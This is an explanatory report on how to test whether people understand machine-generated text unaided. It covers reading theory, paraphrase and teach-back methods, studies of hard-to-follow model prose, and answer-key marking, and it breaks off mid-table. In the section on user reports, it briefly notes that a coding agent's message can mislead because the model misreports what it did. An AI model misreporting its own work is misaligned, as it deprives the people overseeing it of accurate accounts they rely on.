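# Measuring whether people can understand machine-generated text without AI help

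## What does it mean to understand a machine-generated text without help?

Machine-generated text is writing produced by a computer program, such as a chatbot's answer, a summary of a medical record or a status report from a program that changed code overnight. People read a lot of this text and make decisions based on it. Researchers test whether readers understand a text by asking them to restate it, answer questions about it or use it to carry out a task. The theory behind these tests comes largely from the psychology of reading and predates the programs that now generate text.

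Most machine-generated text now comes from language models. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Developers then train it further. In one common method, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass certain tests. The training procedure rewards attempts that pass by adjusting the model to make similar attempts more likely. The basic method checks only the answer, so it doesn't penalize wording that nobody can follow.

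Developers compare models using capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that score whether a model's answers are correct. *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) catalogues how researchers evaluate language software and includes MMLU, a benchmark of 57 tasks that require general knowledge and problem solving. When no program can check the output, developers often use an AI judge, a language model prompted to score text, usually text that another model wrote. One study in the catalogue prompted a model to rate fluency from 1 to 5 without giving reasons. Neither method involves a human reader, and researchers disagree about how well an AI judge can replace one.

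Here is an invented example. A coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files by itself, writes to someone who has not seen its session:

> The gate swallowed the second retry, so the nightly run ships on the old baseline. Flip the flag before Friday or the fix won't land.

The intended meaning is that an automatic check hid the failure of the second upload attempt, so tonight's automatic build uses last month's settings. The reader must switch on a named setting before Friday, or the release will go out without the repair. The message has 25 words, none longer than two syllables, and may be entirely true, but a stranger to the session still cannot tell which setting to change.

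### Correct, readable, liked, understood, usable

Evaluators often conflate these five properties, partly because they use terms loosely. Belz and colleagues found three papers from 2020 that all claimed to assess "fluency". One didn't define the term further, another used it to mean grammar, and the third used it to mean grammar and logic together. They identified 114 separate criteria across 933 evaluation experiments. When a study's label, its definition and the question it asked evaluators disagree, they advise using the question to determine what the study measured.

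A text is correct if what it says about the world is true. In one study that Belz and colleagues describe, people checked computer-written sports summaries against the web and marked an average of 19 errors per summary, but that count doesn't measure what a reader would take from the summaries. Checking whether a source supports a text is a narrower test, and it doesn't measure this either. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, gave four commercial systems a report on a fictional company and asked for its quarterly revenue. The report put "total revenue" at $847.2 million. One system rounded the figure, and another wrote only "revenue", which a reader might not take to mean the total. All four answers would pass a yes-or-no check for support. The paper proposes a finer classification but tests no readers, so it shows that supported answers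 can differ in these ways but not how often they mislead people.

Readers can fail to understand a text that looks easy to read. Readability formulas give better scores to texts with short, common words and short sentences, and the agent's message has plenty of both. But the formulas don't measure whether the reader knows what "the gate" is.

Liking is also different from understanding. One study in the catalogue asked ChatGPT's users whether they would like to use the system frequently, and their answers averaged 3.95 out of 5. Perceived clarity, the reader's own rating of how clear a text is or how well they understood it, looks closer to comprehension but is also a self-report. Someone who mistakes "the gate" for a firewall may sincerely rate the message's clarity 7 out of 7. To find out whether people have understood a text, a tester needs them to demonstrate it, as in a study that gave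 crowdworkers multiple-choice questions on machine-written medical information.

Being able to act is the last of the five, and it neither requires understanding nor follows from it. A reader may understand the agent's message but lack permission to change the setting, or may press the button a colleague points to without learning why. *The Legibility Problem*, an Asimov Press essay on AI in science, links the two more closely, arguing that people cannot deploy discoveries they cannot interpret. But its own example of metformin suggests a weaker link. Millions of people have taken this diabetes drug over some 70 years, although scientists still do not fully know how it works. A doctor can still understand the prescribing instructions completely, because understanding a text does not require understanding everything about the thing it describes.

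### Kintsch's three levels

"Understood" itself covers several achievements. The psychologist Walter Kintsch and his co-workers separated them by asking what a reader retains. Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990), in *Sentence Memory*, distinguish three levels:

- The surface level holds the exact words and phrases.
- The textbase holds the statements that the text makes, whatever their wording.
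- The situation model holds the state of affairs that the text describes, joined to what the reader already knows.

In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson illustrate the difference with a passage about the heart. It explains that blood flows from the upper chambers to the lower ones through openings, which are called valves because they open in only one direction, like trapdoors. A reader with a sound textbase could recite this and report that it was about valves. To draw correct conclusions about how the heart works, the reader must also recall how the chambers are arranged and place the valves between them. Kintsch and Rawson use the levels to describe what readers represent and do not claim that the mind stores them separately.

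The 1990 paper analyses an experiment by Susan Zimny that distinguished the levels. She wrote 18 short texts about familiar routines such as going to the cinema. Participants then judged whether each test sentence had appeared in the text. Some sentences were verbatim, some were slightly reworded, and others stated things that a reader could infer but that were not in the text. The rest were new, and either fitted the context or were unrelated to it. Separate groups took the test immediately, after 40 minutes, after two days and after four days.

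A verbatim sentence matches the reader's memory at all three levels. A reworded one matches at the textbase and the situation model, and an inference matches only at the situation model. Subtraction therefore isolates each level. The researchers first turned the rates of "yes" answers into d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of how familiar a sentence seems after correction for a general readiness to say yes. They needed the correction because people said yes on weaker evidence as the days passed. Then:

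- surface strength = d′(verbatim) − d′(reworded)
- textbase strength = d′(reworded) − d′(inference)
- situation-model strength = d′(inference) − d′(new but fitting)

Readers remembered the wording only in the immediate test. Their memory of the textbase was strong at first and then faded, though some of it remained after four days, while their memory of the situation model stayed steady throughout. Kintsch and colleagues caution that rates of forgetting depend on the material and the task. The texts also followed routines that everyone knows, so the researchers knew in advance what situation model to expect. Readers of a message about an unfamiliar build system have no such routine to rely on.

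A stranger reading the agent's message can form the textbase but not the situation model. Any fluent reader can tell that something called the gate swallowed something called the second retry, and that the old baseline is the result. Kintsch and Rawson explain that a word that refers back to something stays unresolved when the reader has no candidate in mind, or when no candidate stands out. The stranger has no candidate for "the gate" because the gate came up only in the agent's session, so rereading the message will not supply one.

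### What a paraphrase, a question and a task can reach

Each of the three kinds of test can measure only the textbase level of understanding or go further, depending on what the tester accepts as success.

| Test | Response possible from the textbase alone | Response that calls for a situation model |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "The gate ate the second retry, so tonight's run goes out on the old baseline." | "A check hid the failure of the second upload, so tonight's build uses last month's settings." |
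| Question | What swallowed the second retry? "The gate." | Did the second upload succeed? "No, but the check hid the failure." |
| Task | Search the settings for the word "flag". | Switch on the right setting before Friday. |

Guerrero and Wiley (2018), in *Effects of text availability and reasoning processes on test performance*, had 96 undergraduates read science passages and answer multiple-choice questions, half of them with the passages still in front of them. Text-based questions had answers that appeared in the passage in the same or similar words. Inference questions required students to combine several parts of the passage or apply it to a new case. Having the text available raised scores on text-based questions by 0.94 standard deviations, a large effect, but made no detectable difference on inference questions. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence about a student's situation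 model if the student could have looked it up.

The split did not appear in an earlier experiment that Guerrero and Wiley cite. Undergraduates read a text written for ninth-graders, and access to the text helped them with both kinds of question. Guerrero and Wiley's own passages were harder. A question's level therefore depends partly on how difficult the text is for the people reading it.

Their second experiment is relevant to paraphrase, although the 48 students wrote explanations rather than strict restatements. Two raters sorted the explanations by whether they got the causes and effects right. Students who wrote good explanations did better on inference questions but not on text-based ones. The advantage was not uniform, because weak explainers who had also explained the passage aloud while rereading it outscored those who had not. Even so, the result supports marking a paraphrase on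 whether it says what led to what, since a reader can swap in synonyms without understanding the passage.

Asking readers to do a task using the text comes closest to what the writer of a message usually wants, but the result is harder to interpret. A reader may understand the text and still fail because they lack a password, or may succeed without understanding it by guessing correctly between two switches.

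### What "unaided" rules out

An unaided reader reads the text without AI tools or help from whoever produced it. The reader may not paste the message into a chatbot or ask the agent which flag it meant, but may reread the text, use an ordinary dictionary and draw on prior knowledge. An engineer who has worked on the same build system for a year may know at once what "the gate" is. Because prior knowledge affects understanding in this way, a study has to state who its readers were, and its result holds for people like them.

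The restriction matters because an explanation is a second text, and a reader who relies on one is no longer being tested on the original. If the reader asks a chatbot with access to the project's files, gets a clear account of the hidden upload failure and then paraphrases the message perfectly, the tester has learned that the chatbot explains well. If the chatbot guesses wrongly, the reader's mistaken paraphrase will count against a message that the reader might have understood alone.

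Comprehension with AI help is also worth measuring, especially for predicting how an office will cope, because people have AI tools at work and will use them. But it doesn't show whether readers can understand a text on their own, since their grasp of one model's output then depends on another model, or on the same one. Sarkar and colleagues mention earlier work on double-checking AI output that proposed, as a design principle, that a language model should not audit itself. They also point to survey evidence that people with more confidence in AI do less critical thinking. Such people may be the least likely to notice a bad explanation.

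### Working definitions

Time to correct paraphrase and referent completeness are two measures that combine these ideas. Web searches found no published study that uses either term, so the definitions below are provisional.

- **Answer key**: the list of statements, fixed before the test, that a correct paraphrase must contain.
- **Correct paraphrase**: a restatement in the reader's own words that contains every required statement of the answer key and contradicts none.
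- **Time to correct paraphrase**: the time from first seeing the text to giving a correct paraphrase of it.
- **Censored time**: the record of a reader who had not succeeded when time ran out. The true time is known only to be longer.
- **Referring expression**: a word or phrase that picks out a particular thing, such as "the flag" or "it". The thing is its **referent**.
- **Referent completeness**: the share of a text's referring expressions whose referents an unaided reader identifies correctly. A reader who identifies seven out of ten scores 0.7.

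Both have close counterparts in the catalogue by Belz and colleagues. "Speed of Understanding" covers how fast people understand an output, and the example study timed how long they took to choose a response when asked how well they had understood an explanation. Because people rated their own understanding, someone who confidently misread the explanation could still get a fast time. The 1990 paper by Kintsch and colleagues gives another reason to be cautious about raw speed. In its second experiment, novices judged sentences quickly from wording and textbase, while experts also used a situation model and took longer. Time to correct paraphrase counts the time until the reader gives a restatement that is correct according to the answer key.

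Referent completeness is related to "Clarity of Referents", a criterion used in a 2005 competition in automatic summarisation. Assessors judged whether a reader could easily tell who or what each pronoun and noun phrase meant. However, an assessor who already knows the story may find every reference easy. Referent completeness instead counts the referents that readers without that knowledge identify correctly.

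## Is machine-generated text getting harder for people to follow?

Many people who work with language models say that machine-generated text is getting harder to follow, and they point to specific problems. Research has addressed the question less directly. In 2026, one team counted difficult constructions in models' writing and another counted signs of trouble in people's conversations with chatbots, but neither compared how well readers understand text from older and newer models.

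### What users report

A 2026 post, *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target*, lists problems from its author's work with coding agents. (LLM stands for large language model.) The author notes that a model's message can mislead either because it is unclear or because the model misreports what it did, and lists only problems with unclear writing.

One problem is coined labels. The agents wrote "3-submission backtest budget", "end-of-episode parallelization" and "deception-affordance example", and each time the author had to ask what the phrase meant, even with the session to refer to. A commenter who tried to decode all three guessed that the first was a quota on backtests per submission, but did not know what the backtests were.

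The agents also used different terms for the same thing. "The report" could become "the document" or "the deliverable" in the next line, so the reader had to work out whether the terms meant the same thing. They used shorthand where precision mattered, and in one case dropped the ending of a name in a settings file.

The author suspects that several of these habits arise because agents write as if the reader had followed every step of the session. In another commenter's example, an explanatory note inside a program warned that only the first step of a procedure worked. A model updated the note to begin "All 8 steps run", which makes little sense to anyone who never saw the old warning.

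Other complaints are that machine-generated text is too wordy. In Normcore Tech's *Write for people* (2026), a newsletter issue from August, a programmer reports no longer being able to follow the titles and descriptions of pull requests, the notes that explain a proposed change to shared code. The newsletter contrasts "Bumped dependencies", which is enough to tell a colleague that some software packages were updated, with an inflated version that takes 27 words. The articulacy post also calls models too wordy. People therefore call text hard to follow both when it has too little in it and when it has too much, and a single cause may not explain both problems.

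*Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's guide to one of its 2026 models, warns that in long sessions the model can write text that is hard to follow, including chains of arrows and references to thinking that the user never saw. The guide covers differences from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, which suggests that the problem is new or worse in Fable 5, but it gives no figures for either model.

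Not everyone has noticed a decline. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* quotes a customer who finds that model's responses "clearer and more concise" than those of Opus 4.8. Quotations in a product launch are advertising, but complaints are also a skewed sample because people seldom post about messages they understood.

### Why it might be happening

The articulacy post proposes several causes and presents them as an outsider's hypotheses:

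- Developers' rewards capture what they want only imperfectly, and training amplifies the errors.
- An AI judge often grades an attempt with the whole session in view, so a message loses nothing by omitting what the judge has already seen.
- In training, agents write mostly for other programs, such as helper agents, graders and later copies of themselves that work from a condensed history.
- A model cannot tell how closely the user has been watching, so it does not know how much to repeat.

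The author adds that good writing is hard to specify and harder to verify, so developers have no score to improve. The post reports no experiment, but some of its ideas are testable. One commenter wondered whether models would write more clearly if the judge saw only a random fragment of the session. If the second hypothesis is right, a model trained that way should write messages that make more sense on their own.

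### Counting difficult constructions

Psychologists had found in experiments that certain sentence constructions take human readers extra effort. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) examined whether recent models overuse these constructions.

They collected text from 14 models in September and October 2026. Nine were leading or near-leading models: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol from OpenAI, and GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download. The other five were small versions of Llama and Olmo at different stages of training. The models wrote in three settings:

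- **Chat:** Twelve models each held ten conversations on everyday topics, such as getting a first dog. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the user.
- **Coding:** The nine larger models each searched five public software projects for bugs, fixed them and answered questions from a simulated owner. The team analysed only the final reply in each turn.
- **Essays:** All 14 models wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments, 980 in total.

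| Feature | Example from the paper | Why it can slow a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "behaviour the old code never reached" | The thing acted on comes before the actor and the verb, and no "that" announces the clause. |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader has to reanalyse a word that is usually a noun. |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "is_file() swallows that" | Readers use the difference between living and lifeless things to work out who did what. |
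| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader must work out which nouns belong together. |
| Long dependency | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" | The reader must hold "guitar" in memory until "teaches" arrives. |
| Rare word sequence | "verified red" | People read predictable words faster. |

The team measured rare sequences in two ways, for a total of seven measures. One was the rate of neighbouring word pairs that never occur in a reference collection of text. The other was perplexity, which measures how badly a simple statistical model predicts each word from the two before it. For dependencies, they compared sentences of similar length, since longer sentences leave room for longer gaps between dependent words.

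A high count doesn't always mean the text is difficult. The paper's examples of nouns used as verbs include "mirrors" and "pooling", which few adults would find hard to understand. Clark and colleagues also note that object relative clauses are easier to follow when they are common or when one of the nouns is inanimate, as in "the job you hate".

#### Compared with people

The human texts were film and television subtitles for chat, posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange for coding, and 2,934 high-scoring essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. All nine larger models used rare word sequences more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally describe living things. Most also had longer distances between grammatically linked words, more stacked nouns, and more object relative clauses without "that" (as in "the book I read") in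 conversation.

These comparisons are weaker than they sound. For chat and coding, the team did not score the human texts for lifeless subjects or nouns used as verbs. It also used the subtitles and StackExchange posts as the reference collections for rare sequences, so they could not be the baseline for that measure. The finding about all nine models therefore rests on the essays, which compare the models with schoolchildren. In chat, the baseline is scripted speech, and a chatbot explaining mortgages might use more stacked nouns than a film character even if it wrote clearly.

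#### Compared with their own paraphrases

The second comparison avoids the problem of matching genres. A translation program turned each sentence into Japanese and then back into English. In an invented example, "calendar it" returns as "put it on your calendar". The content is the same but the noun is no longer used as a verb, so the model could have used plainer wording. If a feature becomes rarer across thousands of sentences after translation, the model's choice of wording must account for part of the feature's original frequency. The team chose Japanese because translating through a language unrelated to English tends to produce more varied paraphrases.

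In all three settings, text from nearly all the larger models contained rare sequences more often than its paraphrases did. The same was largely true of nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and object relatives without "that". Object relatives *with* "that" were less common than in the paraphrases, which is consistent with a tendency to omit optional words. Stacked nouns and long dependencies were more common in the models' chat and coding text, but mostly not in their essays, where the effects were smaller overall. The researchers suggest that long exchanges may encourage compression, though they did not test this separately.

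Differences among the three Olmo models suggest that training plays a role. The base version was trained only to predict text, and its rare-sequence scores barely changed in translation. The effects were larger in the version trained to follow instructions and largest in the version trained to reason before answering, which resembled the leading models.

Translation programs favour common wording, so they would probably smooth out a distinctive human writer too. The small changes in the Llama and base Olmo text suggest that this is not the whole explanation, but running human writing through the same process would be a better control. The method also cannot detect missing context, because a paraphrase of "The gate swallowed the second retry" would still mention an unexplained gate. Detecting that requires testing whether readers can tell what the words refer to. The experiment is therefore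 more relevant to complaints about dense phrasing than to complaints about messages that assume the reader knows what happened in the session.

#### Is there a trend in these results?

The study compares only one model with its predecessor, and the newer model's writing was easier to follow by these measures. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons (seven measures in three settings). In eight of them, the 95% intervals did not overlap. The smaller differences may be noise, since the study used ten chats and five coding sessions per model, but the direction is consistent.

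A separate analysis by Arena, a platform that compares chatbots, supports the same conclusion. According to a Romanian news report, Playtech's *Claude Opus 5.5 renunță aproape complet la unul dintre cele mai evidente*, the average sentence shrank from 12.14 to 10.03 words between the two versions, while the average reply grew from 453 to 481 words. These figures also describe the text, so they don't show whether anyone understood more.

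Clark and colleagues show that models overuse constructions that slowed people down in earlier experiments. Their own study had no human readers, and a model played the "user". It did not measure misunderstanding, and a reader can take slightly longer over a sentence and still understand it perfectly. *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) goes further than the data when it reports a decline over time for which "readers are paying the price".

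The results may also date quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page already offers a successor to the Fable 5 that the team tested.

### Can training for brevity change a model's grammar?

Clark and colleagues suspect that training with automatically checked answers, combined with limits on how much text a model can handle at once, pushes models towards dense writing. They could not observe the leading models during training, so they tested the idea on a small one, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

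The task was to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. Most events had two correct versions of different lengths, such as "gave his wife a gift" and "gave a gift to his wife". For each event the model wrote 16 sentences, a program scored them, and training made the sentences that beat the group's average more likely. The score was

R = c × f − λ × |y|

Here c is 1 if the sentence expresses the event correctly and 0 if not, f is 1 if the format is right and 0 if not, and |y| is the length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The penalty per token, λ, was 0, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. With a penalty of 0.1, a correct sentence of 7 tokens scores 0.3 and a correct sentence of 8 tokens scores 0.2.

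In half of the 24 training runs, a second term of strength β = 0.04 discouraged the model from drifting away from its original habits. In theory, full training then multiplies the odds of the short version over the long one by

e^(λΔ/β)

where Δ is the number of tokens saved. At the highest penalty, saving one token multiplies the odds by about 12, so a model that began with no preference would end up choosing the short version 92% of the time. At the lowest penalty the figure would be 56%.

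The preference for short versions rose with the penalty, gradually when the second term was on and almost at once when it was off. Without either the penalty or the second term, the preference ranged from 0% to 100% between otherwise identical runs. With any penalty and no second term, the model omitted "that" more than 98% of the time in the two constructions it was trained on where the word is optional. People, by contrast, are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

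The model also dropped "that" after "sure" and "so", although training had included neither case. Only one of four unrelated constructions changed, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only without the second term.

Nobody told the model to write densely, so the experiment shows that a length penalty is enough to change grammar. But "knew the answer was wrong" is clear without "that", and whether such a penalty also leads to coined labels and arrow chains remains untested. The paper gives no evidence that the developers of the nine larger models used one. Pressure towards brevity also doesn't explain the 27-word pull request. Clark and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and also note that they covered only English, a small selection of models, and few topics and software projects.

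### Signs of trouble in real conversations

Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, studied how people responded to chatbot answers in more than 84,000 conversations about finance and health, which American users of ChatGPT and Gemini had volunteered for research. They looked for two kinds of *repair*, the linguistic term for what people do when a conversation goes wrong, such as repeating themselves or asking what the other person meant.

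The first was a repeated prompt. A program removed common words from each prompt and compared the rest with every earlier prompt in the conversation. It calculated three scores and kept the highest:

- the similarity of the two sequences of characters
- the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in the two prompts together
- 0.85 times the share of the shorter prompt's words that also appear in the longer one

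A score of 0.72 or more counted as a repetition. Some ordinary follow-ups also meet this threshold. Suppose a user asks "What is a Roth conversion ladder?" and later "How much tax is due on a Roth conversion ladder?" All three remaining words of the first question recur in the second, so the pair scores at least 0.85, although the user may have understood the first answer and moved on.

The second sign was a request for clarification. The team trained a classifier to separate confusion about the chatbot's answer ("I don't get your answer") from questions about the subject ("what does this term mean"), and analysed only the first kind. The classifier agreed closely with human labels on held-out messages (an F1 score of 0.971, where 1 is perfect). But if a user asked about a label the chatbot had just invented, the classifier might count the message as a question about the subject and so exclude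 it from the analysis.

Wang and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and an odds ratio of 2 means the odds double. If 10% of comparable conversations contained a repeated prompt, an odds ratio of 2.13 would raise that to about 19%.

| | Finance: repeated prompt | Finance: clarification | Health: repeated prompt | Health: clarification |
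|---|---|---|---|---|
| User looks up a fact | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| User wants to learn about a subject | 1.80 | 2.57 | 0.99 (n.s.) | 1.31 |
| User does complex research | 2.13 | 1.28 | 1.71 | 1.22 (n.s.) |
| One more formatting element per 30 words of answer | 1.10 | 0.91 (n.s.) | 1.12 | 0.78 |

*Values marked "n.s." are not statistically significant at the 5% level.*

The user's purpose was more consistently associated with repair than any feature of the answer was. Looking up a fact was associated with less repair in every column. Formatting, such as bullet points and bold type, was associated with more repeated prompts in both subjects but fewer requests for clarification in health.

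Longer answers went with fewer repeated prompts, with an odds ratio of 0.997 per word, or about 0.74 per 100 extra words. In finance, longer answers went with fewer requests for clarification when they had few content words for each function word (such as "of" or "the"), and with more requests when they had many. Word count alone doesn't show whether the extra words explain the material or add unfamiliar terms.

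Similarly, more varied vocabulary went with fewer repeated prompts when answers were short, but this advantage faded as answers grew longer. The pattern appeared in both finance and health, which makes it more credible than the results found in only one. Wang and colleagues suggest that readers have a "complexity budget" and can cope with one demanding feature if the others stay modest. This is their interpretation, and they did not measure any such capacity.

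These findings are all associations. People doing complex research probably have longer conversations, which give more chances for a prompt to match an earlier one, but the published models do not include the number of prompts as a predictor. The odds of a repeated prompt were about four times as high with Gemini as with ChatGPT, but users chose their own chatbot, so differences in the people or their questions could explain that gap.

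Counting repairs also misses readers who misunderstand without noticing, like the reader who takes "the gate" for a firewall, and those who give up in frustration. The counts are best read as a record of problems that readers noticed, and Wang and colleagues say future work should check them against established measures of mental effort.

### What would show a trend

The conversations date from July to October 2025, so they cannot show whether the 2026 models are harder to follow. Comparing these results with those of Clark and colleagues cannot establish a trend either, because one team counted users' reactions and the other counted constructions.

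A direct test would give older and newer models the same record of a piece of work and ask each to write a report on it for a stranger. Unaided readers from one pool would paraphrase the reports, and markers would score all the paraphrases against one answer key. Reports would be assigned to readers at random, and no one should read two reports on the same work, since the first would help them understand the second. All the readers should take the test in the same period because, as Clark and colleagues point out, people may get used to machine-generated prose. Readers in 2026 may understand phrasing that would have confused them in 2024.

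Having every model report on the same record leaves out part of what users experience. Newer agents take on jobs lasting hours or days that older ones could not have finished, so they have more complicated work to report. A second comparison could have each model report on work typical of its time. If readers understood reports from old and new models equally well in the first comparison but understood the new models' reports less well in the second, the likely reason would be that the work has become harder to explain, while the models' ability to explain it has not changed.

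## How can a reader's paraphrase be marked right or wrong?

A marker compares the paraphrase with the answer key. This method combines two older practices. Government writers and hospital staff ask people to restate a document or an instruction in their own words, and psychologists score what people recall of a text one statement at a time.

### Where the method comes from

The current US government guide, *Paraphrase testing*, tells agencies to interview six to nine people separately. Each person reads a section and explains what it means in their own words. The interviewer writes down the explanation without correcting it, then asks open questions, such as what the person would do after reading the page. The interviewer also asks what problems other people might have with the text, because some readers find it easier to describe those than to admit their own confusion. An archived page,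 *Testing Your Documents*, calls the same interview "protocol testing", a name the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) still uses.

The guide's examples come from the VBA, which handles benefits for US veterans. One of its letters used the term "service-connected disability", meaning a disability that can be traced to military service. One veteran thought it meant a disability that happened at work, and another thought it had to come from combat. Every reader said the letter was clear, yet several would have done something other than what the VBA wanted.

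The guide treats each misunderstanding as a fault in the text and doesn't require a score. That is enough for an agency revising a letter, but it doesn't provide a way to compare two models' reports. *Test for understanding*, from the same series, recommends small paraphrase tests before large comparative studies.

Doctors and nurses use a similar check called teach-back, in which the patient restates the instructions and the clinician corrects any mistakes. Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, studied 483 patients leaving a Dutch emergency department. The first 239 had only the usual conversation with a doctor. The next 244 also had a teach-back conversation with a nurse, which took 1 minute 39 seconds on average. A researcher who had listened to the doctor then asked each patient about the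 diagnosis, the treatment, follow-up appointments and the symptoms they should come back for. The researcher scored each answer from 1 (no comprehension) to 4 (complete comprehension).

Without teach-back, 49.0% of patients had incomplete comprehension of at least one topic, compared with 11.9% of patients with teach-back. When researchers phoned two to four days later, the figures were 53.1% and 34.1%. The study was neither randomised nor blinded, and the teach-back group had just practised answering questions on the same four topics. Teach-back also corrects the misunderstandings it reveals, so the 49.0% figure is the better guide to how well the doctors' original explanations worked by themselves.

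An average score can also hide serious omissions. Patients without teach-back averaged 3.72 out of 4, although about half of them had missed something, and a patient who misses just one instruction can go home unaware of a danger sign. This is a reason to mark a paraphrase correct only if it includes every essential statement.

Some research on machine-written instructions doesn't ask readers to paraphrase them. *Patient-Representing Population's Perceptions of GPT-Generated Versus Standard Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* measured "understanding" by asking whether people agreed that the information was clear and easy to understand. For the treatment section, 86% agreed about the GPT-written version and 68% about the standard one, a difference that was not statistically significant. These ratings measure perceived clarity, so a reader who misunderstood the text could still give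 a high one, as the veterans who misread "service-connected" would have.

Scoring by statements comes from psychology. In *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, Kintsch and van Dijk (1978) divided a text into propositions, each made up of a predicate, such as a verb, and the things it applies to. For example, "police harass students" becomes (HARASS, POLICE, STUDENT). One paragraph of a report about student members of the Black Panther Party and the police yielded 46 propositions. Of the undergraduates who read the whole report, 31 immediately wrote down everything they could remember, 32 did so after a month and 24 after three months.

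The researchers gave credit for meaning, whatever words the student used. They sorted each proposition in a student's answer into one of four groups:

- a reproduction of something in the text
- a reconstruction, which the student had inferred from what they remembered and what they knew about the world
- a comment about the text itself, such as "the report started with"
- an error or something unclassifiable

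Even students who wrote immediately produced only 17.3 propositions about that paragraph on average. A key that required all 46 would fail almost everyone, including people who understood the paragraph well. These students wrote from memory. A reader who can see the text should include more, but the tester still has to decide which statements matter.

### Writing the answer key

The tester should write the answer key before reading any paraphrases, to avoid the temptation to adjust it to fit a common misreading. The best source for the key is what the writer meant, checked against the facts.

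Russell, Jacobson and Pavlic (2024), in *Improving Patient Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, took their key from each patient's own clinician. At a US veterans' hospital, staff asked patients about six matters:

- their diagnosis
- any new medicines
- care at home
- how long the illness would last
- reasons to return
- whom to see next

Patients could look at their written instructions while answering questions. Staff then asked the clinician the same questions, and markers gave each patient's answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it matched the clinician's. The 20 patients with standardised instructions scored significantly higher than the 25 whose clinicians had written whatever they chose. The gains on individual topics were significant only for how long the illness would last and reasons to return.

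This kind of key tests more than reading. If the old instructions left out how long the illness would last, a patient could understand them perfectly and still lose the mark. The standard wording may also have influenced what the clinicians said, which would raise the scores without any change in the patients. Nurses also usually explained the instructions in person, so the patients had help understanding them.

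For the coding agent's message about the gate, suppose that the setting is called strict_uploads. The key then has four statements:

1. An automatic check hid the failure of the second upload attempt.
2. As a result, tonight's automatic build uses last month's settings.
3. The reader must switch on strict_uploads before Friday.
4. Otherwise the release will go out without the repair.

These statements describe what happened without using the message's own terms. Kintsch and van Dijk write propositions that stay much closer to the wording, and call their own list "surfacy". A list like theirs would begin with (SWALLOW, GATE, RETRY), which a reader could match by repeating the sentence.

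The message never names strict_uploads, but the answer key should still include the name because the reader needs it. The tester should also record that the message omits it. Then, when readers miss statement 3, the tester can attribute the error to the missing information rather than to careless reading.

Each statement should be small enough for a marker to judge as a whole. Statement 3 is a borderline case because it contains a setting, a direction (on) and a deadline. The tester can split it into three, or rule in advance that a paraphrase must include all three to get the mark. Splitting shows more precisely where readers go wrong, but gives markers more decisions to make.

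Next, the tester decides which statements are required. If the reader's only job is to change the setting, statements 3 and 4 may be enough. An engineer who has to find out why the upload failed needs all four. A paraphrase can pass if it omits an optional statement, but not if it contradicts one.

Readers should know what purpose they are reading for. Kintsch and van Dijk point out that people take different things from the same text depending on their goals. Someone reading Boccaccio's *Decameron* to learn about women in fourteenth-century Italy will pick out different details than someone following the plot. When readers have no clear goal, the theory cannot predict what they will treat as the gist, so a marker cannot fairly penalise them for choosing differently.

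### Marking three paraphrases

A marker marks each statement as present if the paraphrase expresses it in any words, absent if the paraphrase leaves it out or is too vague to tell, and contradicted if the paraphrase says something incompatible with it. Here are three invented answers to the agent's message, with all four statements required.

| Paraphrase | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The second upload failed but an automatic check hid that, so tonight's build is using last month's settings. I have to turn on strict_uploads by Thursday night, or the release won't include the repair." | present | present | present | present |
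| "A check hid the failed second upload, so tonight's build has last month's settings. I need to turn off strict_uploads before Friday." | present | present | contradicted | absent |
| "The gate ate the second retry, so the nightly run goes out on the old baseline. I should flip the flag by Thursday or the fix doesn't land." | absent | absent | absent | absent |

Only the top paraphrase is correct. Its writer must already know the project, because the message doesn't name the setting.

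The middle paraphrase gets two of the four statements right, but anyone who acted on it would do the opposite of what the agent's message meant. This mistake is easy to make because the message uses "flip" without giving a direction. A study should report contradictions separately from omissions, since readers can ask about something they know is missing but will probably go ahead if they are confidently wrong.

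The bottom paraphrase copies the message with a few substitutions, such as "ate" for "swallowed". Changing "before Friday" to "by Thursday" suggests the reader understood the deadline, but statement 3 also requires the setting and the direction. If the tester had split that statement into three, this reader would have earned one mark.

### Checking that markers agree

Two people should mark every paraphrase without seeing each other's marks or knowing which model wrote the text. The percentage of marks on which they agree can be misleading, because two people marking at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

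κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of marks on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each mark. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose 25 readers paraphrase the agent's message. Each paraphrase gets one mark for each of four statements, for 100 marks in total. To keep the example simple, "not present" covers statements that the paraphrase either omits or contradicts.

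| | Marker B: present | Marker B: not present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marker A: present** | 60 | 10 | 70 |
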